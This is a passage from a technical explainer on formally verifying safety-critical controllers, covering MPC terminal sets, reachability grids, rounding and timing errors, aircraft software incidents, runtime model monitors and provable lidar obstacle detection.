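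They then tested the result on a simulated car with ε set to one metre, while a monitor compared the car's motion with the model. The car never violated the safety property. With the best controller, the motion broke the model's assumptions 8 per cent of the time on a rectangular course at 6.3 m/s, and 66 per cent of the time on a fast course at 29.5 m/s. The theorem does not apply when those assumptions are broken, so Bohrer and colleagues' statement that the guarantees apply most of the time is true of their slower courses but not of the fast one.

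Kopylov and colleagues then turned to a real vehicle, the US Army's autonomous Polaris MRZR, and also required it to reach each waypoint with the right heading. In ordinary coordinates, the formulas took hours even to simplify. Describing the vehicle through the centres of its tightest left and right turns helped, because it split the safety condition into parts with only two coordinates each. The time needed to decide inequalities can grow doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. The proof still took several months and was at least four times as large as that of Bohrer and colleagues.

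In its model, the vehicle is a point that moves on flat ground and can change its steering instantly. The real MRZR responds more slowly, so although the safety check derived from the proof worked in a simple simulation, the team could not use it on the vehicle. The theorem guarantees that a safe action exists for some length of time but, unlike the theorem about the car, gives no minimum, because the model allows the controller to act at any moment. An engineer therefore cannot use it to determine how often the controller must act.

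### A plan that can always be extended

MPC plans only a short way ahead, so a plan can satisfy every constraint within its horizon and still lead to a crash just after it. For example, suppose the car is again travelling at 10 m/s, 6 metres from the obstacle, with a horizon of half a second. Continuing at the same speed covers 5 metres and breaks no constraint, but the car needs 10 metres to stop. A few cycles later, no valid plan exists and the solver returns nothing.

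The usual remedy is to require that the last predicted state lie in a terminal set. This is an invariant set in which a simple law, such as full braking or an LQR, keeps the plant within all its constraints. For the car, the condition d ≥ v²/(2b) defines a suitable set. The proof that the solver never runs out of plans then takes three steps:

1. In one cycle, the solver finds N commands that respect the constraints and end in the terminal set.
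2. The machine executes the first command. If the model is exact, the plant is now where the plan predicted, and the other N − 1 commands still lead into the terminal set.
3. The simple law adds one more command, which keeps the plant in the terminal set. Together these N commands are a valid plan for the next cycle.

A valid plan in one cycle therefore guarantees a valid plan in the next, which control theorists call recursive feasibility. The solver can look for a better plan, but if it runs out of time, the machine can use the old plan with its extra command. With a suitable penalty on the final state, the objective value of the best plan also falls from cycle to cycle and acts as a Lyapunov function.

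The argument is most fragile in step 2. If the brakes are slightly weaker than modeled, the remaining commands may leave the vehicle outside the terminal set. Designers therefore plan with tighter constraints than the real ones, and they must prove how large the extra margin has to be.

If the terminal set is small, the solver needs a long horizon to reach it, which takes longer to compute. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies the maximal safe set, the largest valid terminal set, as the ideal choice.

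### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes this set for nonlinear plants without guessing a formula. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain it as a game in which one player chooses the controller's commands u and the other chooses the worst possible disturbance w, such as wind or another aircraft. The calculation finds every state from which the disturbance can force a collision whatever the controller does. From all other states, some sequence of commands avoids a collision.

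The standard method divides the state space into a grid and stores a number V in each cell. At first V is the distance to the nearest forbidden state, with a negative sign inside the forbidden region. The computer then works backwards in time in small steps, updating every cell by the rule

V(x) ← min( V(x), max over u of min over w of V(x + f(x, u, w)·Δt) )

where f gives the plant's motion. A cell's number drops if even the best command, against the worst disturbance, leads to a cell with a lower number. Once the numbers stop changing, the cells with V ≤ 0 are the ones to avoid. The slope of V also shows which command to give at the edge of the safe set. For the braking car, this calculation would recover the curve d = v²/(2b), up to the accuracy of the grid.

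The price is the size of the grid, which the following table gives for 100 points per state variable and four bytes per cell.

| State variables | Example | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | car: gap and speed | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | two aircraft: relative position and heading | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 6 | rigid body moving and turning in a plane | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | drone: position, orientation and their rates of change | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

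Each new variable multiplies the work by 100, which limits how much faster hardware can help. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves the two-aircraft problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, with 51 points per variable. Earlier robots relied on sets that took minutes to hours to compute in advance, and such a set is out of date as soon as the road turns icy. A robot that recomputes the set in every cycle could account for the new friction, but Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested their solver as a safety filter in that situation.

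With four state variables, the computation takes 16 milliseconds for 31 points per variable and 222 milliseconds for 51. They write that the exponential growth is unchanged and that they "only move the constants". At the 51-point grid's speed per cell, 10¹² cells would take about nine hours, if they fitted into the card's 20 gigabytes of memory.

For plants whose dynamics separate in the right way, Bansal and colleagues describe a method that avoids a grid over the full state space by splitting the dynamics into smaller subsystems and solving each separately. It has produced exact sets for a drone model with ten state variables hovering near one attitude. *DeepReach*, which *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on, replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates V. This scales to more variables, but the approximation can be wrong,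 so someone then has to verify the network.

### Why the absence of a network is not what matters

Explicit MPC shows that these proofs do not all depend on the controller having no neural network. If the plant and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, engineers can solve the MPC problem in advance for every state. The resulting control law is piecewise affine, meaning that the state space divides into regions and the command in each region is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

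So is a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The limited controller for the stick shows how close the two are. It commands 4 for x below −0.5, −8x up to 0.5, and −4 above that. Two ReLUs give exactly the same function:

u = −4 + max(0, 4 − 8x) − max(0, −4 − 8x)

This small network gives the same command as the original law in every state, so every proof about the original law also holds for the network. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves more generally that ReLU networks of a size known in advance can represent any explicit MPC law exactly. The proof uses the fact that a network with N layers of n + 1 units each can represent the maximum of N affine functions of n variables.

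The number of regions can be very large. If the controller plans 20 steps ahead for one command with an upper and a lower limit, each planned command is at the upper limit, at the lower limit or in between, which allows up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations. Most never occur, but *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the number of regions typically grows exponentially. In practice, developers therefore train a network to approximate the law instead of copying it exactly, and then have to bound the error.

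A controller's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The terminal-set proof works for an MPC law with billions of regions because it relies on how the optimisation problem is built, so nobody has to check the regions. A trained network with as many pieces usually comes with no comparable account of its structure, so a verifier has to work through the pieces themselves. An explicit program with millions of unexplained branches would be just as hard to verify.

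### Many joints and many contacts

A humanoid with 30 joints has 72 state variables: the angle and speed of every joint, plus the position, orientation and velocities of its trunk. Even a grid with two points per variable, which is too coarse to be useful, would have about 5 × 10²¹ points. The LQR calculation is easy with 72 variables, but its proof holds only near one posture and while the same parts of the feet stay on the ground.

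Each contact changes the equations of motion. When a foot lands, the joint speeds change abruptly, and the ground can push the foot but not pull it. If each of a robot's two feet can touch the ground at four corners, there are 256 combinations of touching and not touching, not counting slipping or hand contacts. An invariant must hold through every switch between combinations that the robot might make. Handling objects causes similar problems, and a short list of variables can't describe the state of something like a towel.

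Differential dynamic logic can describe such switches, but somebody has to find the invariant. Kopylov and colleagues doubt that their largely manual approach would extend even to a wheeled vehicle with friction, actuation delays and uneven ground. They hope machine learning can find some of the missing steps, which a prover could then check.

Weekly and Bayen list humanoid balance and foot placement among the future uses of their solver. The solver can handle only about four state variables, so it would have to work on a much simpler model, such as one that tracks only the robot's centre of mass. A proof for the whole robot would also need a bound on how far its 72 variables can depart from that model while its feet strike the ground.

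## From a proof about a model to a running machine

The rule that keeps the car from hitting the obstacle is an inequality between real numbers. The car that applies it has a sensor with limited accuracy, a compiled program, a processor shared by several tasks, and brakes that wear. Each of these can break the guarantee even if the algebra is correct, so engineers have to extend the proof to cover them or protect the car in some other way.

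### Sampling and rounding

The theorem about the car already allows for sampling, or reading the sensors only at intervals, as long as the machine keeps to the period T. Rounding is still a problem because the theorem uses exact real numbers, while a processor stores each number in a limited number of bits.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) uses a simple robot to show how rounding can make a controller unsafe even when the proof about its model is correct. The robot drives along a corridor towards a wall at distance p and chooses a speed v once every T seconds. If it can only drive forwards, any v with p − Tv ≥ 0 is provably safe. At the wall, p is zero and the only safe choice is v = 0. If rounding turns this 0 into 0.000001, the robot pushes into the wall. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the same error can recur in every cycle and the robot creeps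 forwards until it reaches the wall.

The remedy is to let the robot reverse. If the speed can be wrong by up to δ, the robot must choose v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, which makes it back away from the wall at a speed of at least δ.

Teuber and colleagues generalise this as a game in which one player chooses a command that the original proof permits and an opponent adds any error up to a stated limit. Their method has three steps:

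1. **Check the rule.** In every state, at least one permitted command must stay safe whatever error the opponent adds. A computer can decide a formula that guarantees this.
2. **Check the controller.** The command that the controller actually chooses must always be one of those commands.
3. **Generate the code.** A tool called Daisy decides how many bits to give each variable and proves that the total rounding error stays within the limit.

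The worked example uses the formula v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), with T = 1. At the wall, the commanded speed is −0.5. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.25, the command becomes −0.256. A further error of 0.25 in the speed raises it to −0.006, which is still negative, so the robot doesn't hit the wall.

Knowing that an error of 0.25 is harmless also lets designers speed up the code by using fewer bits per number. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error was at most 0.0000054, and computing each command took 68 clock cycles on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. Using at most 17 bits per number reduced this to 30 cycles.

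Teuber and colleagues then applied the method to four small neural networks. They write that it extends to other kinds of controller.

| Network | Verification with exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Code generation | Cycles per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three choices | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
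| Aircraft collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

The first cruise controller already had a safety proof, but its control rule failed step 1 because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the rule and prove it again. The rule for the car in the previous section has the same weakness. With b = 5 m/s², it allows a car at 10 m/s to start braking exactly 10 metres from the obstacle. If the brakes deliver only 4.95 m/s², the car needs 10.1 metres to stop. The designer can avoid this by setting b in the rule lower than the braking rate the car can deliver.

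When a controller chooses between separate actions, such as braking and accelerating, even a tiny error can flip the choice near the boundary between them. The proof therefore has to show that the machine is safe with either action wherever a flip could happen.

### From the control law to machine code

Engineers often write controllers in C, which a compiler translates into machine instructions. A compiler bug can turn a correct program into incorrect machine code without warning. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria, has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the C program prescribes. The proof assumes that the program does nothing the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

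In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs, mostly in the widely used GCC and LLVM. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translation in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler, but they had found a few bugs in the parts the proof did not cover.

CompCert's guarantee begins with the C program, so someone still has to show that the program computes the control law. VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and others presented in 2018, automates this step. It starts from a model verified in KeYmaera X and replaces every real number with two machine numbers that enclose it, so the program can make each safety check for the worst value between them. Another verified compiler, CakeML, translates the result into machine code, and a chain of proofs connects the executable to the original model.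 As Teuber and colleagues point out, VeriPhy proves the safety of a sandbox that checks the main controller's commands and switches to a fallback when necessary. It does not verify the main controller itself.

### Running on time

Suppose the car's controller should run every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 11.4 metres from an obstacle, which is just far enough for the rule to permit acceleration. If the next run comes 0.1 seconds late, the car accelerates for twice as long as the proof allows, then brakes and hits the obstacle at 3.8 m/s, even though every instruction was correct.

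Other software on the same computer is one cause of such delays. An operating system kernel divides the processor and memory among programs, and a faulty kernel could let a crashing camera program overwrite the controller's data. The seL4 kernel has a machine-checked proof that its code, about 8,700 lines of C when the proof was first completed in 2009, behaves exactly as specified. Later proofs show that the kernel keeps programs out of memory they aren't authorized to use. These proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they mostly cover the kernel's behavior rather than its timing.

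To show that the controller finishes in time, engineers need its worst-case execution time. A typical analysis has three steps:

1. A tool reconstructs all possible paths through the machine code. Every loop needs a limit on its number of repetitions, which an engineer may have to supply.
2. Using a model of the processor, the tool calculates the longest time that each short stretch of code can take.
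3. It finds the path with the largest total.

The second step is hard on modern hardware. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Suppose reading a value takes 4 cycles if it is in the cache and 200 if it is not. A program that makes 1,000 reads will spend between 4,000 and 200,000 cycles on them, depending partly on what ran before it. If the tool cannot prove that a value is in the cache, it has to assume the slow case, so the bound may be many times longer than any observed run.

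On a chip with several processor cores, a program on one core can also slow down a program on another by using the same memory. The bound on the controller's running time then depends on the software on the other cores, such as camera software, and may change when someone updates it. Running time is even harder to bound on GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large networks, because thousands of threads compete for memory and manufacturers publish little about the order in which the hardware runs them. Developers therefore usually measure the time over many runs, but the longest measured time is not an upper bound, since a later run may take longer.

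A neural network's running time is often easier to analyse than an explicit program's. A feedforward network, in which data pass through the layers once, performs the same multiplications and additions each time it runs, whatever the input. This is why Teuber and colleagues could give an exact number of cycles for each of their networks.

An MPC solver instead improves its plan step by step until the plan is good enough, and the number of steps depends on the state. It often needs more steps when a constraint starts to limit the plan, for example when the car gets close to an obstacle. The table compares the computation that different controllers do.

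| Controller | Work in each cycle | Does the amount depend on the situation? |
|---|---|---|
| PID or LQR | one short formula | no |
| Feedforward network | one pass through all layers | no |
| MPC solved online | repeated improvement of a plan | yes |
| Driving network that writes out its reasoning | one pass for each piece of text | yes |

A controller without a network therefore doesn't necessarily have a predictable running time. Engineers can cap the number of solver steps, and for some kinds of problem they can prove in advance that a certain number is enough. Without such a proof, the machine has to fall back on its previous plan when the solver runs out of time. A feedforward network does a fixed amount of computation, but its running time can also vary if it shares a GPU with other programs.

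### Flipped bits and the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command from its pilots. The event lasted about four to five seconds and probably happened while control was passing between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), according to the French accident investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people were injured, according to FlightGlobal's report on the American investigation, *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*.

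Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the bulletin to airlines, traces the weakness to ELAC B computers running software version L104. Earlier versions of the software did not have it. Airlines therefore had to return to version L103+ before the next flight, which took about three hours of work per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 American aircraft it covers might need the change.

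*Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, warns that in the worst case the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. It describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" in the October event. The sun's role is also uncertain. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, says that no solar proton storm was in progress that day and that a cosmic ray is more likely.

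Either kind of particle can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. A proof about a program assumes that the memory still holds what the program wrote there, so it does not cover this fault. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual protections, some of which he used himself as a developer of landing gear software for the Airbus A380:

- Error-correcting memory stores additional bits that reveal and repair a flip. It does not protect data while they are in the processor's own registers.
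- Three computers can do the same calculation and vote, so that two correct results overrule a wrong one.
- The software can keep three copies of critical data. In the A380 software, one copy had all its bits inverted.

Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check and that its software protection was too weak. He calls this a guess, and the American investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

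Many processors for cars use lockstep, in which two cores execute the same instructions, often a few cycles apart, and a circuit compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the circuit reports a fault within microseconds. Lockstep detects bit flips inside the processor that error-correcting memory misses, but comparing only two cores doesn't show which is right, so the machine also needs a safe way to respond to a fault.

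The more memory a controller uses, the more bit flips it is likely to have from radiation. SIDC reports that during a severe solar storm in November 2025, the error rate in aircraft memory could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a bit would flip about every 17 hours in an unprotected controller with one megabyte of data, and about every 25 minutes in a network with 10 million parameters of four bytes each. Many of the flips in the network would hardly change its output, so the difference in danger is probably smaller than the difference in rate. Flips are much rarer for both on the ground, because the atmosphere absorbs most of the radiation.

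### A faulty sensor and the Boeing 737 MAX

Redundant processors do not help if all of them receive the same wrong measurement. MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its final report that the left angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had calibrated incorrectly, read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down again and again while the pilots tried to raise it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing acknowledged that wrong angle-of-attack data had activated MCAS on both flights.

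MCAS responded to the reading as its designers had specified. A proof that the code matched its specification could have succeeded, because the mistake was in the design. The Indonesian investigators criticised the reliance on one sensor and found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong. In control terms, the pilots were part of the plant, and Boeing's model of them was inaccurate.

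The American regulator allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they disagree by too much. It activates only once per event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

More sensors would not have been enough without a sound way of combining their readings. SIDC describes Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that pitched down violently in 2008, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units produced brief false spikes in the angle of attack, and two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight control computers to command the nose down. The Australian investigators attributed this to the faulty unit combined with a limitation in the software's design. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm that processed the readings.

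### Checking the model while the machine runs

ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, checks during operation whether the plant still behaves as the proof's model allows. It takes a model in differential dynamic logic and derives a formula that compares the state before and after each step. Whenever the formula is true, the model provably permits that step.

For a car that brakes at a rate b from speed v, the formula after t seconds would include

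v⁺ = v − b·t and d⁺ = d − v·t + b·t²/2

where v⁺ and d⁺ are the new speed and gap. If b is 5 m/s² and the car starts at 10 m/s, its speed should be 9.5 m/s after a tenth of a second. On a wet road that halves the braking, it is 9.75 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm. ModelPlex can also derive a monitor that checks the controller's commands in the same way.

An alarm can come too late. If the wet car was exactly 10 metres from the obstacle when it began to brake, it will still hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even though the monitor detected the problem within a tenth of a second. The machine therefore needs spare distance or braking force to use after an alarm. Because measurements are never exact, the formula must also tolerate small deviations, and the safety proof must allow for the same deviations.

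The monitor gets all its information about the plant from sensors. If a radar always overestimates the gap by two metres, the error is the same before and after each step, so the measured change in the gap is correct and the monitor raises no alarm. Comparing the radar with an independent sensor could reveal the error. Boeing's revised MCAS compares its two angle-of-attack sensors in this way.

### Can a proof say anything about the world?

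Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He argues that verification works well for software because people have defined exactly what each instruction means, but nobody has such a definition for a machine moving among people. He expects, at best, a guarantee about a rough approximation of the machine's behaviour over a short time.

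Dalrymple and colleagues had addressed the same difficulty a few months earlier in their framework for guaranteed safe AI. Their guarantee has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Anyone who doubts the guarantee can then examine the world model's assumptions separately from the proof.

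The world model can also be a set of possible models, some with probabilities attached and others without. Wherever feasible, it should include more behaviours than the real world has. For the car, the designer could replace b = 5 m/s² with "any value from 3 to 5 m/s²". At 10 m/s, the car would have to start braking 16.7 metres from the obstacle instead of 10. The proof would hold on many more roads, but the car would have to be more cautious on dry ones.

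This answers part of Dickson's objection. A wide enough range can cover errors in a quantity the designer has thought of, and road tests can show whether the range is wide enough. But no range can cover an effect that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to safety. For a robot in a busy kitchen, it is unclear how anyone could establish that the list of effects is complete. For a car's brakes, the list is much shorter and engineers have decades of measurements.

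Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably contributed too, but engineers clearly benefited from models that were only approximate.

The benefit of verification depends on what the designers include in the model. Verifying the original MCAS against a model in which an angle-of-attack sensor can fail would have exposed the danger before the aircraft flew. But a verifier could have certified the same design as safe if the model assumed that sensors are always right.

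## Perception, where a specification is hardest to write

The safety rule for the car treats the gap d to the obstacle as a known number. In practice, perception software has to estimate it from camera images, radar echoes or laser measurements, and sometimes it misses the obstacle altogether. The rule then permits the car to accelerate because the controller's data show an empty road, and the car hits the obstacle even though the theorem is still true. Allowing for an error of a metre or two in the proof would not help, because missing an obstacle causes a much larger error in d.

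Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. (This is not the Bansal who wrote about Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.) In three of the crashes, the system failed to detect, respectively, a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator, a cushion that protects the end of a barrier. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person's presence. Four crashes are a small sample, and the review does not claim that these failures were the sole causes. In all four, however, the vehicle's controller lacked the basic information that something was in the way.

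### Why "pedestrian" has no formal definition

To prove that perception software is correct, an engineer first has to define "correct". For a camera, the specification might be "whenever the image contains a pedestrian, report a pedestrian". A full-HD colour image is a list of about six million numbers, so the specification would have to state which such lists contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that down. A pedestrian may be pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair or visible only as a pair of legs behind a parked van, and each of these looks different at dusk.

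One could instead define an image by its cause, so that it contains a pedestrian if a person was in view of the camera. This definition is easy to understand, but a proof based on it would need a mathematical model of human bodies, clothes, lighting and lenses. Developers avoid this problem by having people label thousands of images. The labels define "pedestrian" by example, which is enough to train and test a network, but they don't specify the right answer for an unlabelled image.

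*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety, gives an example of the same gap. A physicist who has discovered an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually write it as a program, but cannot write down the image processing that lets them recognise their mother at a glance. Engineers can verify the steering program because they have both the program and a statement of where the rocket should go, but they have no equivalent of either for recognising a face.

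Collision avoidance needs much less than recognition. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, point out that a car has to stay out of the combined area that all obstacles occupy, and that this area is the same whatever the obstacles are. The car therefore needs only two facts about each one:

- **Its distance.** An estimate that is too short makes the car brake early. An estimate that is too long can cause a crash, so the proof needs a limit on overestimation.
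- **A line on the road that the car must not cross.** The line has to cover most of the obstacle's width as seen from the car. Anything completely hidden behind the obstacle can be ignored, because the car would have to hit the obstacle first.

Engineers can express both in metres and degrees. They can also specify when a sensor must notice an obstacle, for example "a solid object at least half a metre tall, standing within 75 metres, reflects laser light back to the car".

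### Detecting an obstacle with trigonometry

A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The type that Bansal and colleagues analysed stacks 64 lasers above one another and spins them around. At each horizontal angle it records a column of 64 distances, one per laser. An existing algorithm called Depth Clustering uses no neural network to separate the ground from obstacles in these columns:

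1. It assumes that the lowest beam in the column hits the ground.
2. It calculates the slope of the line from each reflection to the next one up. On flat ground the slope is 0 degrees, and on a vertical wall it is 90 degrees.
3. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle, along with every point above it in the column.

Suppose the lidar is 2.18 metres above the road, neighbouring beams are 0.3 degrees apart, and a box stands 20 metres ahead. One beam hits the road half a metre in front of the box. The next two beams up are 5 and 16 centimetres above the road when they reach the box's distance.

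If the box is 10 centimetres tall, only the lower of these beams hits it. The slope from the road to that reflection is about 6 degrees, so the algorithm treats the box as road. If the box is 20 centimetres tall, both beams hit it. The slope changes from 0 to 6 degrees and then from 6 to 90, and the second change is far above the threshold.

Bansal and colleagues prove that two hits on an upright obstacle are always enough for the algorithm to detect it. If the slope to the first hit is α degrees, the two changes in slope are α and 90 − α degrees. These add to 90, so at least one is 45 or more. A single hit is enough only if its slope exceeds the threshold. They prove in the same theorem that the algorithm misses the obstacle in all other cases.

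Beams spread apart with distance, so the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect gets taller further away. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above the resulting curve, which gives a simple rule:

height ≥ a·distance + b

where a and b depend on the lidar and its mounting. If a road standard sets the smallest height H that a car has to detect, the guaranteed detection distance is (H − b)/a, or the lidar's own range if that is shorter. With the 64-laser lidar, the exact bounds stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres in all the cases they plotted, including a surface leaning at 60 degrees and an obstacle 27 centimetres off the ground.

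The guarantee has three conditions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range must return a measurable reflection. Rain, fog, dust and smoke can prevent this, and so can very absorbent, transparent or mirror-like surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams not to pass on either side of it. At 75 metres, this takes about 17 centimetres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The roof lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground 6.7 metres away, so the car needs other sensors for anything closer.

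Further results in the paper cover sloping ground and small errors in the measured distances.

### A check on recorded traffic

Bansal and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a dataset published by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away to be in the roof lidar's view. The algorithm passed the automatic check on 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and accepted all of them as detected. In 153 cases they attributed the failed check to labels that were too large or out of place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

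This result is encouraging, but the people who had analysed the algorithm also decided which misses to excuse. Many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same vehicle in successive frames. Even if they were all independent, finding no misses would only show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500. The test is useful mainly because it found no sign that the proof's conditions fail on ordinary roads in good weather.

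### From detection distance to speed

*Perception Simplex* uses this lidar detector to check the neural network in Baidu's Apollo 5.0, the software that drives the car. If the detector finds an obstacle that the network has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, a simple safety program brakes.

For this to work, the car must always be able to stop within the guaranteed detection distance, minus a safety margin. The latency formula derived earlier converts this condition into a speed limit. In simulation, the car could brake at 7.5 m/s² and had to detect obstacles at least 0.75 metres tall, about the height of a saloon car's rear. Bansal and colleagues assumed a computing delay of 10 milliseconds and a margin of 0.1 metres, and calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h.

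That limit implies a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. This lidar has half as many lasers as the one in Waymo's data and spreads them over twice the angle. The table applies the same formula to other conditions.

| Condition | Guaranteed detection | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the lidar's full range | 100 m | 38.6 m/s |
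| 0.75 m obstacle, clear air | 21 m | 17.7 m/s |
| The same obstacle in haze | 10 m | 12.1 m/s |
| The same obstacle in dense fog | 1 m | 3.6 m/s |

The last two rows use the paper's rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. The rule doesn't account for the beam also weakening as it spreads out, so the actual loss is probably smaller. A car would still have to measure the visibility to determine which limit applies.

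The proof therefore limits this car to less than half the speed that its lidar's range would allow. Better hardware can recover most of the lost speed. A lidar guaranteed to detect the obstacle at 75 metres, as the one in Waymo's data would be in clear air, would raise the limit to about 33 metres per second.

The assumed computing delay was too short. The researchers measured up to 38 milliseconds for detection and up to 10 more for the fault check. With a delay of 48 milliseconds, the limit falls to 17.4 metres per second. If the lidar also turns ten times a second, an obstacle can go unmeasured for another 100 milliseconds, which lowers the limit to 16.7. These corrections are small, but a car driving at 17.71 metres per second would have no guarantee.

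Bansal and colleagues simulated 2,400 approaches to a stationary vehicle, repeating each combination of speed, distance and software setting ten times. When they made Apollo's network miss the vehicle, outcomes below the speed limit matched those of a car that braked immediately, but above the limit the car with the faulty network crashed more often. The experiment did not test the limit closely, because speeds rose in steps of 5 metres per second and the fastest run below the limit was at 15.

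The guarantee covers only obstacles that the network fails to detect and that are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the safety program brakes. Once the network detects it, the program releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. They chose this design because swerving or stopping might cause a worse collision, and the safety program cannot determine which outcome is better.

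### Landing an air taxi

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to an aircraft that descends vertically with a lidar on its underside. Its simpler condition requires every side of an obstacle to be at least twice as wide as the largest gap between neighbouring beams. If the beams are 1 degree apart, the aircraft is certain to detect a one-metre cube within 28.6 metres.

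The algorithm treats whatever its first beam hits as the ground, so it would identify the top of a flat obstacle directly under the aircraft as the landing site. To detect such an obstacle, the software separately compares the measured distance with the aircraft's height above the site. The proof therefore also depends on an accurate altitude.

The aircraft's speed limit during descent depends on how hard it can brake. Assuming a fixed worst case of strong wind, a full load and two failed engines leaves 1.34 m/s² of braking. The researchers instead had the flight controller estimate the available braking continuously and used the lowest recent estimate. In a simulation with moderate wind, that value averaged 4.25 m/s², and the aircraft landed from 100 metres in 34.2 per cent less time. It also stopped above obstacles placed in its path 50 metres up, with no collisions in any run. The simulation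 contained no neural network, so the researchers treated every obstacle as one that a network had missed.

The faster landing weakens the guarantee. With a detection distance of 28.6 metres and a delay of 0.1 seconds, braking of 4.25 m/s² allows a descent at about 15 metres per second. If two engines then fail in the assumed worst conditions, the aircraft needs roughly 86 metres to stop. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft is unsafe until it has slowed down, but argue that a collision would also require an undetected obstacle at that moment. Their argument is plausible, but it makes the guarantee probabilistic. An aircraft that stops above a persistent obstacle has to hover until a person helps it land.

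### What the geometry leaves out

Lidar geometry shows only where surfaces are, so the detector cannot read road signs, traffic lights or lane markings. It would not stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction. It can also miss wires, thin poles and objects below the minimum height, and it needs enough reflected light to detect anything.

A car that relies on geometry alone also can't tell whether a person at the kerb is about to cross. At 10 m/s, braking at 7.5 m/s², it needs 1.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking at 2 m/s covers 2.7 metres in that time. It would therefore have to slow down for every pedestrian that close to its lane. Human drivers avoid this by judging which way people are looking and walking, but nobody has a formal specification for that judgement.

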